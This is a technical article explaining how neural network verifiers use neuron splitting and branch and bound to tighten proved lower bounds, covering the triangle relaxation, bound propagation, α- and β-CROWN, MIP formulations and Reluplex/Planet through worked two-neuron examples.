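# Neuron splitting for tighter verified bounds on neural networks

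## Verified bounds and the neurons that loosen them

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as it should on every input in some region. Testing can't prove this when the region contains infinitely many inputs, as it usually does, because it covers only one input at a time. Many verifiers therefore compute a bound, a number that the network's output provably never falls below in the region. If the bound is high enough, the proof is complete. Bounds that are quick to compute tend to be too low, but neuron splitting can raise them. The verifier picks a neuron whose behaviour over the region is uncertain, bounds the network's output separately for each of the neuron's two possible cases, and keeps the lower of the two results. Programs that repeat this step, a method called branch and bound, currently lead the field. *The 7th International Verification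 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combined branch and bound with fast bounding on graphics processors.

### The verification question

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as the implication that if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. The most familiar case is the robustness of an image classifier, which scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. For a correctly classified photograph, X is the set of images that differ from it by at most ε in every pixel value, and Y is the set of outputs in which the correct class still scores highest. One competition benchmark uses small colour photographs with ε = 1/255,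 a single step on the usual brightness scale. Another uses a network with 138 million parameters, and in some of its instances all 150,528 pixel values can vary at once.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) converts different properties to one form by appending a final layer to the network. This layer outputs a single number y, and the property holds exactly when the minimum of y over the region is above zero. For robustness against one rival class, the layer subtracts the rival's score from the right class's score. With ten classes there are nine rivals, so robustness requires either nine such checks or a few more layers that pick out the smallest of the nine differences.

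Subtracting the scores before bounding them can prove a property that bounding them separately cannot. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives an example that amounts to a rival class with score 2 + s and a right class with score 4 + s + t, where s and t can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Bounded separately, the scores range over [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap, so comparing the ranges doesn't prove that the right class scores higher. Subtracting the rival's score from the right class's gives 2 + t, which is always at least 1, so the property holds.

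An input in the region with y ≤ 0 is a *counterexample*, and a single counterexample refutes the property. A verifier is *sound* if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier, such as any that relies on a single lower bound, must sometimes answer "unknown". A lower bound of 0.2 proves y > 0, but a lower bound of −0.2 may mean that a counterexample exists or only that the bound is loose.

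A mathematically sound verification method can still give wrong results when implemented in software. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, but Ladner and colleagues still list eight of the thirteen tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can make the two disagree when y is extremely close to zero.

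### Stable and unstable neurons

A hidden neuron's *pre-activation*, z, is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. An activation function turns z into the neuron's output, a. The usual choice in this field is ReLU, a = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron has two phases, active (z ≥ 0, so a = z) and inactive (z ≤ 0, so a = 0), and it is linear within each. If every neuron stayed in one phase throughout the region, the whole network would be a single linear formula. That formula would be easy to minimise over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes y smaller.

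To find out which neurons keep one phase, the verifier computes *intermediate bounds*, proved limits l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases it is *stable*, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function without losing precision. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is *unstable*, meaning the bounds don't determine its phase. Neuron splitting removes only looseness that comes from unstable neurons.

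Interval arithmetic is the way to get l and u that takes the least computation. It passes ranges through the network instead of numbers. It adds two ranges by adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. It multiplies a range by a negative weight by multiplying both ends and swapping them, and it applies ReLU to both ends. The inputs need a known range, which they usually have. Pixel brightness, for example, runs from 0 to 1. The method's weakness is that it ignores every relation between quantities. Albarghouthi's example is a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

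A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to see what this does to a proof. Let x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and let

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).

The property y > 0 is true. When both neurons are active, their outputs sum to (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the sum is that neuron's pre-activation, which is also at most 2. So the true minimum of y is 0.5, which it reaches along the whole edge x1 = 1.

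Interval arithmetic puts both pre-activations in [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. Each output lies in [0, 2], so the lower bound on y is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. No input reaches this bound, because both neurons would have to output 2 at once, which requires x2 = 1 for one and x2 = −1 for the other. Tightening the intermediate bounds would not improve the result, because each pre-activation reaches both −2 and 2.

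### The triangle relaxation

A *relaxation* is a simpler set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of the network and possibly some false ones. Its minimum can only be lower than the true minimum or equal to it, so a positive result is still a proof. For an unstable ReLU, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed three inequalities:

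a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

They enclose a triangle when plotted with z on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical axis. Its two lower sides follow the ReLU exactly. Its upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which lies above the ReLU except at the two ends. No convex shape fits one ReLU more tightly on this plot, because bending the upper side down towards the ReLU would make the shape non-convex.

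The gap between the upper side and the ReLU is u(z − l)/(u − l) for negative z and −l(u − z)/(u − l) for positive z. It grows as z rises to 0 and shrinks after that, so it is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l).

A neuron with a wide range can loosen the bounds less than a neuron with a narrower one if the wide range lies mostly on one side of zero. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with range [−2, 18] to one with range [−4, 4]. By the formula, the largest gap is 1.8 for the wide neuron and 2 for the narrow one. At the point examined in the paper, z is 8 for the wide neuron and 0 for the narrow one, and the gaps are 1 and 2.

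Since the triangle consists of linear inequalities, the verifier can hand the relaxed problem to a *linear programming* (LP) solver, a program that finds the exact minimum of a linear expression under linear constraints. In the small network l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Making y small means making both neuron outputs large, and the minimum puts both on their upper sides:

y = 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1.

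At x1 = 1 this equals −0.5. This lower bound is tighter than the −1.5 from interval arithmetic because the LP keeps the relation z1 + z2 = 2x1, but it still doesn't prove y > 0.

In deeper networks, the verifier can also use the LP to tighten l and u. After relaxing the neurons up to some layer, it minimises and maximises each pre-activation in the next layer, and the tighter bounds give smaller triangles there. Ehlers repeats this process several times. Each pass requires two LPs per neuron, and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

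### Bound propagation

*Bound propagation* does not use the solver. It bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above and one line below, then substitutes these bounds layer by layer from the output back to the input, until only a linear expression in the inputs remains. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. The lower line is a = αz, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026).

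The sign of the weight on a neuron's output determines which of the two lines to substitute. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) explain in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that a lower bound on y needs the upper line where the weight is negative, because a large output then makes y small, and the lower line where the weight is positive. In a deep network, this weight is the one accumulated on the way back from the network's output.

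Both weights in the small network are −1, so both neurons get their upper lines and the substitution yields 0.5 − x1, the same expression as before. Its minimum over the box has a closed form: the value at the centre, 0.5, minus, for each input, the half-width of its range times the size of its coefficient. Here that is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Bound propagation matches the LP here, but in general it can't do better and often does somewhat worse, because it uses a single lower line where the triangle has two lower sides. However, it is fast enough that in 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

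### Where the missing 1.0 goes

The true minimum is 0.5 and the relaxed minimum is −0.5. Both occur along the edge x1 = 1, so we can measure along that edge how far each upper line overestimates its neuron.

| x2 (with x1 = 1) | z1 | z2 | Overestimate of ReLU(z1) | Overestimate of ReLU(z2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
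| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is 1.0 everywhere on the edge, and only its division between the two neurons changes. At x2 = 0, for example, the relaxation lets each neuron output 1.5, but in the real network each outputs 1. A verifier that runs the network at this point gets y = 0.5, which shows that the apparent counterexample is spurious.

A relaxation that treats each ReLU separately and uses only its pre-activation cannot be tighter than the triangle. Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of methods shares this limit, then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problems exactly and measure how much it matters. They compared the largest perturbation that a method could prove harmless with the smallest at which an attack fooled the network. The attack's perturbation was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger, and exact LP solving improved only slightly on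 a method that needs much less computation. A weak attack could explain part of this gap, but the relaxation also fell well short in comparisons with exact verification, so a good deal of the gap must come from the looseness of the relaxation.

Some methods get past the limit without splitting. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of single neurons beyond the triangle, and other methods bound several neurons jointly. In the small network, the joint inequality ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 1 + x1 holds throughout the region and raises the bound to 0.5. Finding such inequalities for every neuron of a real network takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) generates them for only a small selection of neurons.

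The sign rule from bound propagation also shows which unstable neurons do not loosen the lower bound. Flipping the signs of both output weights gives y = 2.5 + ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). Both neurons are as unstable as before, and their triangles are the same size. But y now increases with the neuron outputs, so the LP minimum lies on the lower sides of the triangles, where they coincide with the ReLU, and the LP returns the exact minimum, 2.5. An unstable neuron loosens the lower bound only if its relaxation allows an error in the direction that lowers y. In a classifier, the neurons that loosen the bound can differ between rival classes, because each rival class has its own output weights.

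In the flipped network, the result of bound propagation depends on α. With α = 0 for both neurons it also returns 2.5, but with α = 1 the expression becomes 2.5 + 2x1 and the bound falls to 0.5. The verifier can recover this loss by adjusting α until the bound stops improving. Li and colleagues stress that the upper line cannot be adjusted this way. Its position depends only on l and u, which in the original network are already exact for the whole region. Lowering the line therefore requires a smaller range for z, which the verifier can get by considering z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately.

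## Splitting one neuron into its two cases

Cutting the range [l, u] at zero removes the triangle altogether, because a ReLU neuron is linear on each side of zero. A split uses this in five steps:

1. The verifier chooses an unstable neuron with pre-activation z.
2. It makes two copies of the problem and adds the split constraint z ≥ 0 to one (the active subproblem) and z ≤ 0 to the other (the inactive subproblem).
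3. It replaces the neuron's triangle with the line a = z in the active subproblem and with a = 0 in the inactive one.
4. It computes a lower bound on y in each subproblem, with an LP solver or by bound propagation. The other unstable neurons keep their relaxations.
5. It takes the smaller of the two bounds as the bound for the original problem.

The lines in step 3 are exact, so this neuron no longer adds error to either bound. Both lines also lie inside the old triangle, so in each subproblem an LP solver minimises over a smaller set of points, and neither bound can be lower than the bound without the split. The verifier has to do two computations instead of one.

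### Why the smaller bound is valid

Every input in the region has a z that is at least 0 or at most 0, so it belongs to at least one of the two subproblems. Its y is no lower than the bound for that subproblem, and therefore no lower than the smaller of the two bounds. An input with z = 0 belongs to both subproblems, but this doesn't affect the argument because both lines give a = 0 there. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the overlap by writing the inactive case as z < 0.

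The argument still works when the verifier splits a subproblem again. Whenever it stops splitting, every input belongs to at least one *leaf*, a subproblem it has not split, so the smallest leaf bound holds for the whole region. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete* that soundness requires only a bounding method that is sound within each subproblem.

If the verifier splits every unstable neuron, every neuron in a leaf has a fixed phase, so y and all the split constraints are linear in the inputs. Minimising y in the leaf is therefore an LP with no relaxation. The LP solver either finds that no input satisfies the constraints, in which case the verifier drops the leaf, or returns the true minimum and an input that attains it. The smallest of these minima is the true minimum of y over the region. If it is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise, the input that attains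 it is a counterexample. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ leaves, so the process always ends, but for large n the worst case has far too many leaves to solve in practice.

This argument holds only if the verifier keeps the split constraints when it bounds a leaf. Plain bound propagation drops them, and Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound can then remain undecided even after splitting every neuron. They restore completeness by using an LP solver, which keeps the constraints, on the subproblems that bound propagation cannot resolve.

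### The branch-and-bound loop

Splitting every neuron is seldom necessary, because many subproblems already have a bound above zero after a few splits. Branch and bound stops working on a subproblem as soon as this happens:

1. Compute a lower bound on y for the whole region. If it is above zero, stop: the property holds. Otherwise, start a list of open subproblems with the original problem as its only entry.
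2. Pick a subproblem and take it off the list.
3. Choose an unstable neuron in it and split that neuron.
4. Compute a lower bound for each of the two new subproblems, and run the real network on the input where the relaxed minimum lies.
5. If a run gives y ≤ 0, stop: that input is a counterexample.
6. Discard each new subproblem that has a bound above zero or contains no inputs. Put the others on the list.
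7. If the list is empty, stop: the property holds. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If an LP solver computes the bounds, a subproblem with no unstable neurons never goes back on the list. The minimum of its relaxation is an output the network actually produces, so step 5 or step 6 resolves the subproblem.

Bunel and colleagues present the loop as a special case of one that finds the exact minimum. The general loop stores the lowest output that any run of the network has produced and discards every subproblem whose lower bound is above it. To verify a property, it is enough to start this value at 0. They leave open which subproblem to pick, how to split it, and how to bound the results. In their experiments, they pick the subproblem with the lowest bound. The picking order matters mainly when a counterexample exists, since a good order finds it sooner. When the property is true, the verifier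 has to discard every subproblem, and the total number of subproblems is the same in any order as long as the branching heuristic depends only on the current subproblem.

The smallest bound among the leaves is always valid, so a verifier that runs out of time can still return it. Wang and colleagues deliberately stop the loop early to get an incomplete verifier with tighter bounds.

### The small network, split to the end

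In the small network, where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5. Suppose the verifier splits z1 first. In the inactive subproblem ReLU(z1) is 0 and ReLU(z2) keeps its upper line, z2/2 + 1, so

y = 2.5 − 0 − (z2/2 + 1) = 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2.

The lowest value of this expression is 0.5, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, and the verifier discards the subproblem. In the active subproblem ReLU(z1) equals z1, so

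y = 2.5 − (x1 + x2) − (z2/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

This falls to −0.5 at x1 = x2 = 1. The smaller of the two bounds is therefore −0.5, the same as the bound before the split.

It now splits z2 inside the active subproblem, where z2 still ranges over all of [−2, 2]. Both neurons then have a fixed phase, so no relaxation remains.

| Subproblem | Expression for y | Lowest at (x1, x2) | Lower bound | Next step |
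|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | (1, any) | −0.5 | Split z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | Discard |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | (1, 1) | −0.5 | Split z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | Discard |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | (1, any) | 0.5 | Discard |

All three leaves have a lower bound of 0.5, which equals the true minimum, so y > 0 holds. Two neurons have four combinations of phases, but the verifier needed only three leaves because it finished the inactive subproblem of z1 without splitting z2.

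The first split left the overall bound at −0.5, and by symmetry, splitting z2 first would have done the same. The two splits together raise the bound by 1.0, so a split can be useful without raising the bound immediately. The overall bound depends only on the worst remaining point, and before the split the worst points formed a whole edge of the square. Splitting z1 tightened the relaxation everywhere on that edge except at the corner (1, 1), where all of the error comes from ReLU(z2). It also reduced the region where the relaxed y is zero or negative from a quarter of the square to 1/24 of it. A branching heuristic that scored each neuron by the immediate rise in the overall bound would give both neurons a score of zero.

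In other networks the order makes a real difference. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a network with x1 in [−1, 1], x2 in [0, 1], pre-activations 2x1 and x1 − x2, and output −ReLU(2x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The question is whether the output can be −0.5 or lower. If the verifier splits the neuron with pre-activation 2x1, the inactive case means x1 ≤ 0. Then x1 − x2 can't be positive either, so both neurons output 0 and the case is closed. If it splits the other neuron first, it can close neither case, because each contains an input with an output below −0.5: (1, 0) gives −1 in the active case, and (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6 in the inactive case. (A verifier that runs the network on either of these inputs has its answer without any split.)

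### Reluplex, Planet and the common scheme

Two verifiers from 2017 split neurons without describing the process as branch and bound. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs, to search for counterexamples in networks with ReLUs. It stores a neuron's pre-activation and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the pre-activation. It first repairs any violated linear constraints, then any neurons whose two variables are still inconsistent. Each repair can violate another constraint, so the process might never end. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs of each neuron and splits the neuron when the count reaches five. It often needs few splits or none, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which builds on Reluplex for convolutional networks, gives this as the reason for its practical efficiency.

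Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. After Reluplex split about 10% of them, tighter intermediate bounds often settled the phases of all the rest. The number of splits varied widely between properties. Checking that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead took about 570 splits per network. A property about the score of that advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow took about 37,000 splits per network on the 41 networks where Reluplex succeeded, and it timed out on the other four.

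Planet, the verifier for which Ehlers devised the triangle relaxation, searches over phases directly. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a set of logical conditions, fixes the phases of more and more neurons. An LP solver checks whether the relaxed network still admits a counterexample with the phases fixed so far. If it doesn't, Planet rules out every combination of phases that includes those already fixed. If all phases are fixed and the LP still has a solution, that solution is a real counterexample. On a digit recognition network with 2¹⁶² possible combinations of phases, Planet took less than two minutes to prove that changes of up to 8% in the brightness of pixels away from the image's border could not make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it had no answer after four hours.

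*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. They check whether a relaxation contains a point with y ≤ 0, whereas the loop above computes a lower bound on y. These tests are equivalent because the relaxation contains no such point exactly when the minimum of y over the relaxation is above zero. The two programs differ in how they carry out the steps that the loop leaves unspecified.

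| | Reluplex | Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on an unstable neuron's output | a ≤ u | a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) |
| Choice of neuron to split | A neuron that has needed five repairs | Left to the SAT solver's general rule |
| Search for counterexamples | Repairs throughout the search | Only once every phase is fixed |

Planet's upper limit is tighter than Reluplex's. In the small network, Planet's triangle gives a bound of −0.5 before any split, while Reluplex's limit gives −1.5, although both lead to the same three leaves.

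Treating the two programs as one scheme let Bunel and colleagues replace their parts separately. On the ACAS Xu properties, the best combination they tried matched Reluplex's two-hour success rate of 79% in about a hundredth of the time. Some of that gain may come from a faster LP solver. This combination also split the input ranges instead of the neurons, which works well when a network has only five inputs.

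### A split as a binary variable

The same scheme appears in *mixed-integer programming* (MIP), which extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a binary variable δ and four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

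If δ = 0, the third inequality forces a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the fourth forces a = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. Choosing δ is therefore the same as choosing a phase. A MIP solver runs branch and bound over these variables, solving an LP at each subproblem, so it splits a neuron whenever it branches on a δ. Stable neurons need no δ. This helped Tjeng and colleagues verify properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, because a large share of those neurons were stable.

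Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. For a given z, a is largest when the third and fourth inequalities give the same upper bound on a. That happens at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), where a = u(z − l)/(u − l), the triangle's upper side.

The values of δ also explain why the first split of the small network left the bound unchanged. The relaxed minimum at the input (1, 0) has δ = 0.75 for both neurons, so splitting z1, which sets its δ to 0 or 1, rules that solution out. At (1, 1), however, z1 already has δ = 1, and only z2 has a fractional δ, 0.5. A split can remove only relaxed solutions in which the chosen neuron's δ is fractional, so the solution at (1, 1) remains until the verifier splits z2.

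The number of splits the solver needs depends heavily on l and u. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight simple properties that had counterexamples. Reluplex solved all eight. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split. But the encoding they gave Gurobi used one very large constant M where the inequalities above have −l and u. This encoding is just as exact when δ is 0 or 1, but much looser when δ can lie in between. With M = 100, the relaxed minimum of the small network would be −98.5 instead of −0.5. The large constant may well account for part of Gurobi's poor result.

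With tight values of l and u, Tjeng and colleagues were two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbations that fool a network. On a digit classifier, their solver explored an average of 1.91 subproblems per image when they computed l and u for the small region around that image. When they used looser values, computed for all possible images before restricting the region, the average rose to about 650 subproblems and the mean total time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

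A tighter relaxation can also make splits unnecessary. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) keeps one binary variable per neuron but adds inequalities that limit the neuron's output in terms of its individual inputs, where the triangle uses only their weighted sum. There are exponentially many of these inequalities, so the solver adds them only as needed, which cut solving time by a factor of seven on smaller problems. For the small network, the inequalities include ReLU(z1) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(z2) ≤ 1 − x2. The right-hand sides sum to 2, so y is at least 0.5, which proves the property without splitting.

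## Computing bounds inside a case

A split constraint tightens a bound only if the bounding method enforces it. For example, a network might have one neuron, with pre-activation z in [−2, 2] and output y = ReLU(z). Without a split, the lower line with slope a = 0 gives a lower bound of 0, which is exact. In the active subproblem, the verifier minimises z instead of ReLU(z). The minimum is still 0 if the verifier enforces z ≥ 0, but it is −2 if the verifier minimises over all of [−2, 2], which is a worse bound than without the split.

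Plain bound propagation does the second of these, because its last step minimises a linear expression over the input box and cannot include another constraint. The resulting bound is still valid but looser.

In each subproblem of the small network with y = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), the minimum over the whole square happens to lie at an input that satisfies the split constraints, so the problem doesn't appear. It does appear in the flipped version, y = 2.5 + ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). Before any split, with both lower lines at zero, the bound is 2.5. In the subproblem z1 ≥ 0, the expression becomes 2.5 + x1 + x2, which falls to 0.5 at (−1, −1), where z1 is −2 and the split constraint is violated.

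Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound can get stuck even after splitting every neuron. Their example has two identical neurons, both with pre-activation x in [−1, 1], and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The property to verify is that the output, which is always 0, never falls below 0. Splitting both neurons gives four leaves. In two of them the phases agree and the lower bound is 0. In the other two the phases contradict each other, the output becomes x or −x, and the lower bound is −1. These two leaves contain no input except x = 0, but bound propagation can't detect this, and there is no neuron left to split.

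### Giving the constraint to an LP solver

An LP solver can simply add z ≥ 0 as another linear constraint. In the one-neuron example, it then returns 0.

However, Xu and colleagues estimate that an LP takes one or two orders of magnitude longer than bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU), even when bound propagation repeats its computation many times to improve its slopes. Their verifier therefore used bound propagation until 12,000 subproblems were open, and only then solved those by LP. Whenever the LP closed a subproblem, the verifier next tried the larger subproblem it had been split from, because closing that one would remove all the subproblems below it.

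### Tuning the slopes: α-CROWN

Xu and colleagues developed *α-CROWN* from CROWN, the bound propagation method of Zhang and colleagues. It tunes the slope α of each unstable neuron's lower line. In each round, the verifier computes the bound and its gradient, which shows how the bound would change with each slope. It then moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, and brings back any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. Since every slope in that range gives a valid bound, the verifier can stop after any round. Xu and colleagues ran 100 rounds on the original problem and 10 on each subproblem.

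With l and u held fixed and no split constraints, the best slopes give the same bound as an LP over the triangles. But α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that LP, because the slopes also affect the intermediate bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes a version that recomputes each layer's bounds in turn every round before updating the slopes. Changing a slope in an early layer can then tighten l and u in later layers, which shrinks their triangles. An LP can't do this, because the upper side of the triangle isn't linear when l and u are unknowns.

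Xu and colleagues plotted the bounds from the two methods on one problem. The LP bound was much tighter than the bound from propagation with untuned slopes, but α-CROWN soon produced a tighter bound than the LP. A new LP built from the improved intermediate bounds then gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN.

Tuning slopes does not restore the split constraint. In the one-neuron example, the active neuron has no slope left to tune, so the bound stays at −2.

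### A multiplier for each split: β-CROWN

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, moves the constraint into the expression that the verifier minimises. In the active subproblem z is never negative, so βz is never negative either for any β ≥ 0, and subtracting it can only lower the expression:

z ≥ z − βz = (1 − β)z.

We can now minimize the right-hand side over all of [−2, 2] with no other constraint, which gives −2|1 − β|. At β = 0 this is the bad bound of −2. It rises to −1 at β = 0.5 and 0 at β = 1, then falls back to −2 at β = 2. So β = 1 restores the bound that the split had lost, while a poor choice of β gives a looser bound that is still valid.

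The number β is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which sets the penalty for breaking the constraint. An input with z = −1 breaks it by 1, so the term −βz raises the expression there by β, making that input less likely to be the minimizer.

In a larger network, every split neuron gets its own multiplier β. The verifier substitutes from the output back to the input as before, but at each layer it also subtracts βz for every neuron that a split made active and adds βz for every neuron that a split made inactive. After each pass, it tunes the multipliers together with the slopes α and resets any negative β to 0. This adds very little computation to α-CROWN.

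In the flipped network, the subproblem z1 ≥ 0 now gives 2.5 + (1 − β)(x1 + x2), and β = 1 restores the bound of 2.5. In the contradictory leaf where the output was −x, the constraint x ≤ 0 adds βx, and β = 1 raises the bound from −1 to 0.

The multipliers can also reveal that a subproblem contains no inputs. Suppose two splits require x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0.5. If both multipliers equal β, the splits add β(x + 0.5) and β(0.5 − x) to the expression. These terms sum to β for any x, so the bound rises without limit as β grows. Once the bound passes zero, the verifier discards the subproblem without calling an LP solver.

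Wang and colleagues proved that with fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β give exactly the bound of the LP that includes the split constraints. A few gradient steps may not reach the best values, so in practice the verifier gets a slightly looser bound much faster. The method is still a standard remedy. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which studies neural controllers that run in a loop with a physical system, cites it for this purpose.

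In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported that β-CROWN was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with LPs. They also stopped the search early and measured *verified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. β-CROWN achieved higher verified accuracy than verifiers based on semidefinite programming, a tighter kind of relaxation that takes much more computation, and it ran in about a thousandth of the time. The tool built on the two methods, α,β-CROWN, won that year's competition.

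In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report a later run of β-CROWN that shows how much it left unproved. On one digit classifier, it reached a verified accuracy of 71%, close to the 76.5% they list as the upper limit for any verifier. On one classifier of small colour photographs, it reached 47%, with an upper limit of 65%.

### Many subproblems at once

Much of the speed comes from using a GPU, which can bound hundreds of subproblems together in one pass. This is possible because bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, and the subproblems share the same weight matrices, differing only in their l, u, α and β.

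Branch and bound needs only a small change to process subproblems in batches. The verifier takes n subproblems from the list instead of one, splits a neuron in each, and bounds the 2n results together. GPU memory limits n, which Xu and colleagues set to 400 for their smallest network. The first few rounds can't fill a batch that size, because the search starts from a single problem and at most doubles the list each time. Batching wastes no work when the property is true, because the order of the subproblems doesn't matter in that case.

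Xu and colleagues measured how much batching and tuned slopes each contributed. Their baseline was the LP-based verifier of Bunel and colleagues, and all versions chose neurons by the same basic rule.

| Average time per property | Small network, easy properties | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| LP, one subproblem at a time | 522 s | 2,855 s |
| Propagation in batches, slopes not tuned | 587 s | 2,999 s |
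| Propagation with tuned slopes, no batches | 94 s | 287 s |
| Propagation with tuned slopes, in batches | 12 s | 82 s |

Batching alone was slower than the LP baseline, because bounds with untuned slopes are so loose that the search hardly advances. On the easy properties the full method went through 2,589 subproblems on average, against 585 for the baseline, and still finished in a forty-fourth of the time. (The baseline hit the one-hour limit on 54% of the deeper network's properties, so the table probably understates the gain there.)

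Batches have since grown. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports batches of tens of thousands of subproblems for a verifier that splits the input region instead of neurons.

### Freezing or recomputing the intermediate bounds

A split can also narrow the ranges of neurons other than the one it fixes. On the square where x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], let neuron A have the pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1 and neuron B the pre-activation x1 + 2x2 − 0.5. Over the whole square, B's pre-activation ranges from −3.5 to 2.5. When A is active, x1 + x2 is at least 1, so B's pre-activation is at least 0.5, a minimum reached at (1, 0). B is therefore always active in this case and needs no triangle relaxation.

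A verifier that recomputes l and u under the split constraint will detect this, as Reluplex often did in the ACAS Xu networks. If the verifier freezes the intermediate bounds instead, B keeps the interval [−3.5, 2.5] and a triangle relaxation whose largest gap is 1.46.

Most GPU verifiers still keep the intermediate bounds fixed. Wang and colleagues compute them once, at the start, and afterwards change only those of the split neurons, where l or u becomes 0. The reason is that checking the property takes one lower bound on y per subproblem, while a full update takes two bounds for every unstable neuron, each with its own backward pass. In the smallest network that Xu and colleagues tested, which has 3,172 ReLU neurons, that could mean more than 6,000 bounds instead of one. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are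 unstable. A full update in this network can take 10 seconds for a single subproblem.

Freezing l and u is safe because limits that hold for the whole region also hold for any part of it. It also preserves completeness, because once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no triangles remain for l and u to affect. However, the verifier may need extra splits to establish facts that earlier splits already imply.

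### Clip-and-Verify

Zhou and colleagues propose a faster way to update the bounds. Bound propagation writes each neuron's bound as a linear expression in the inputs before turning it into a number, and their verifier stores these expressions from the first pass. When the input region shrinks, the verifier only has to minimise the stored expressions over the smaller region, which takes 0.3 seconds in the example above instead of 10.

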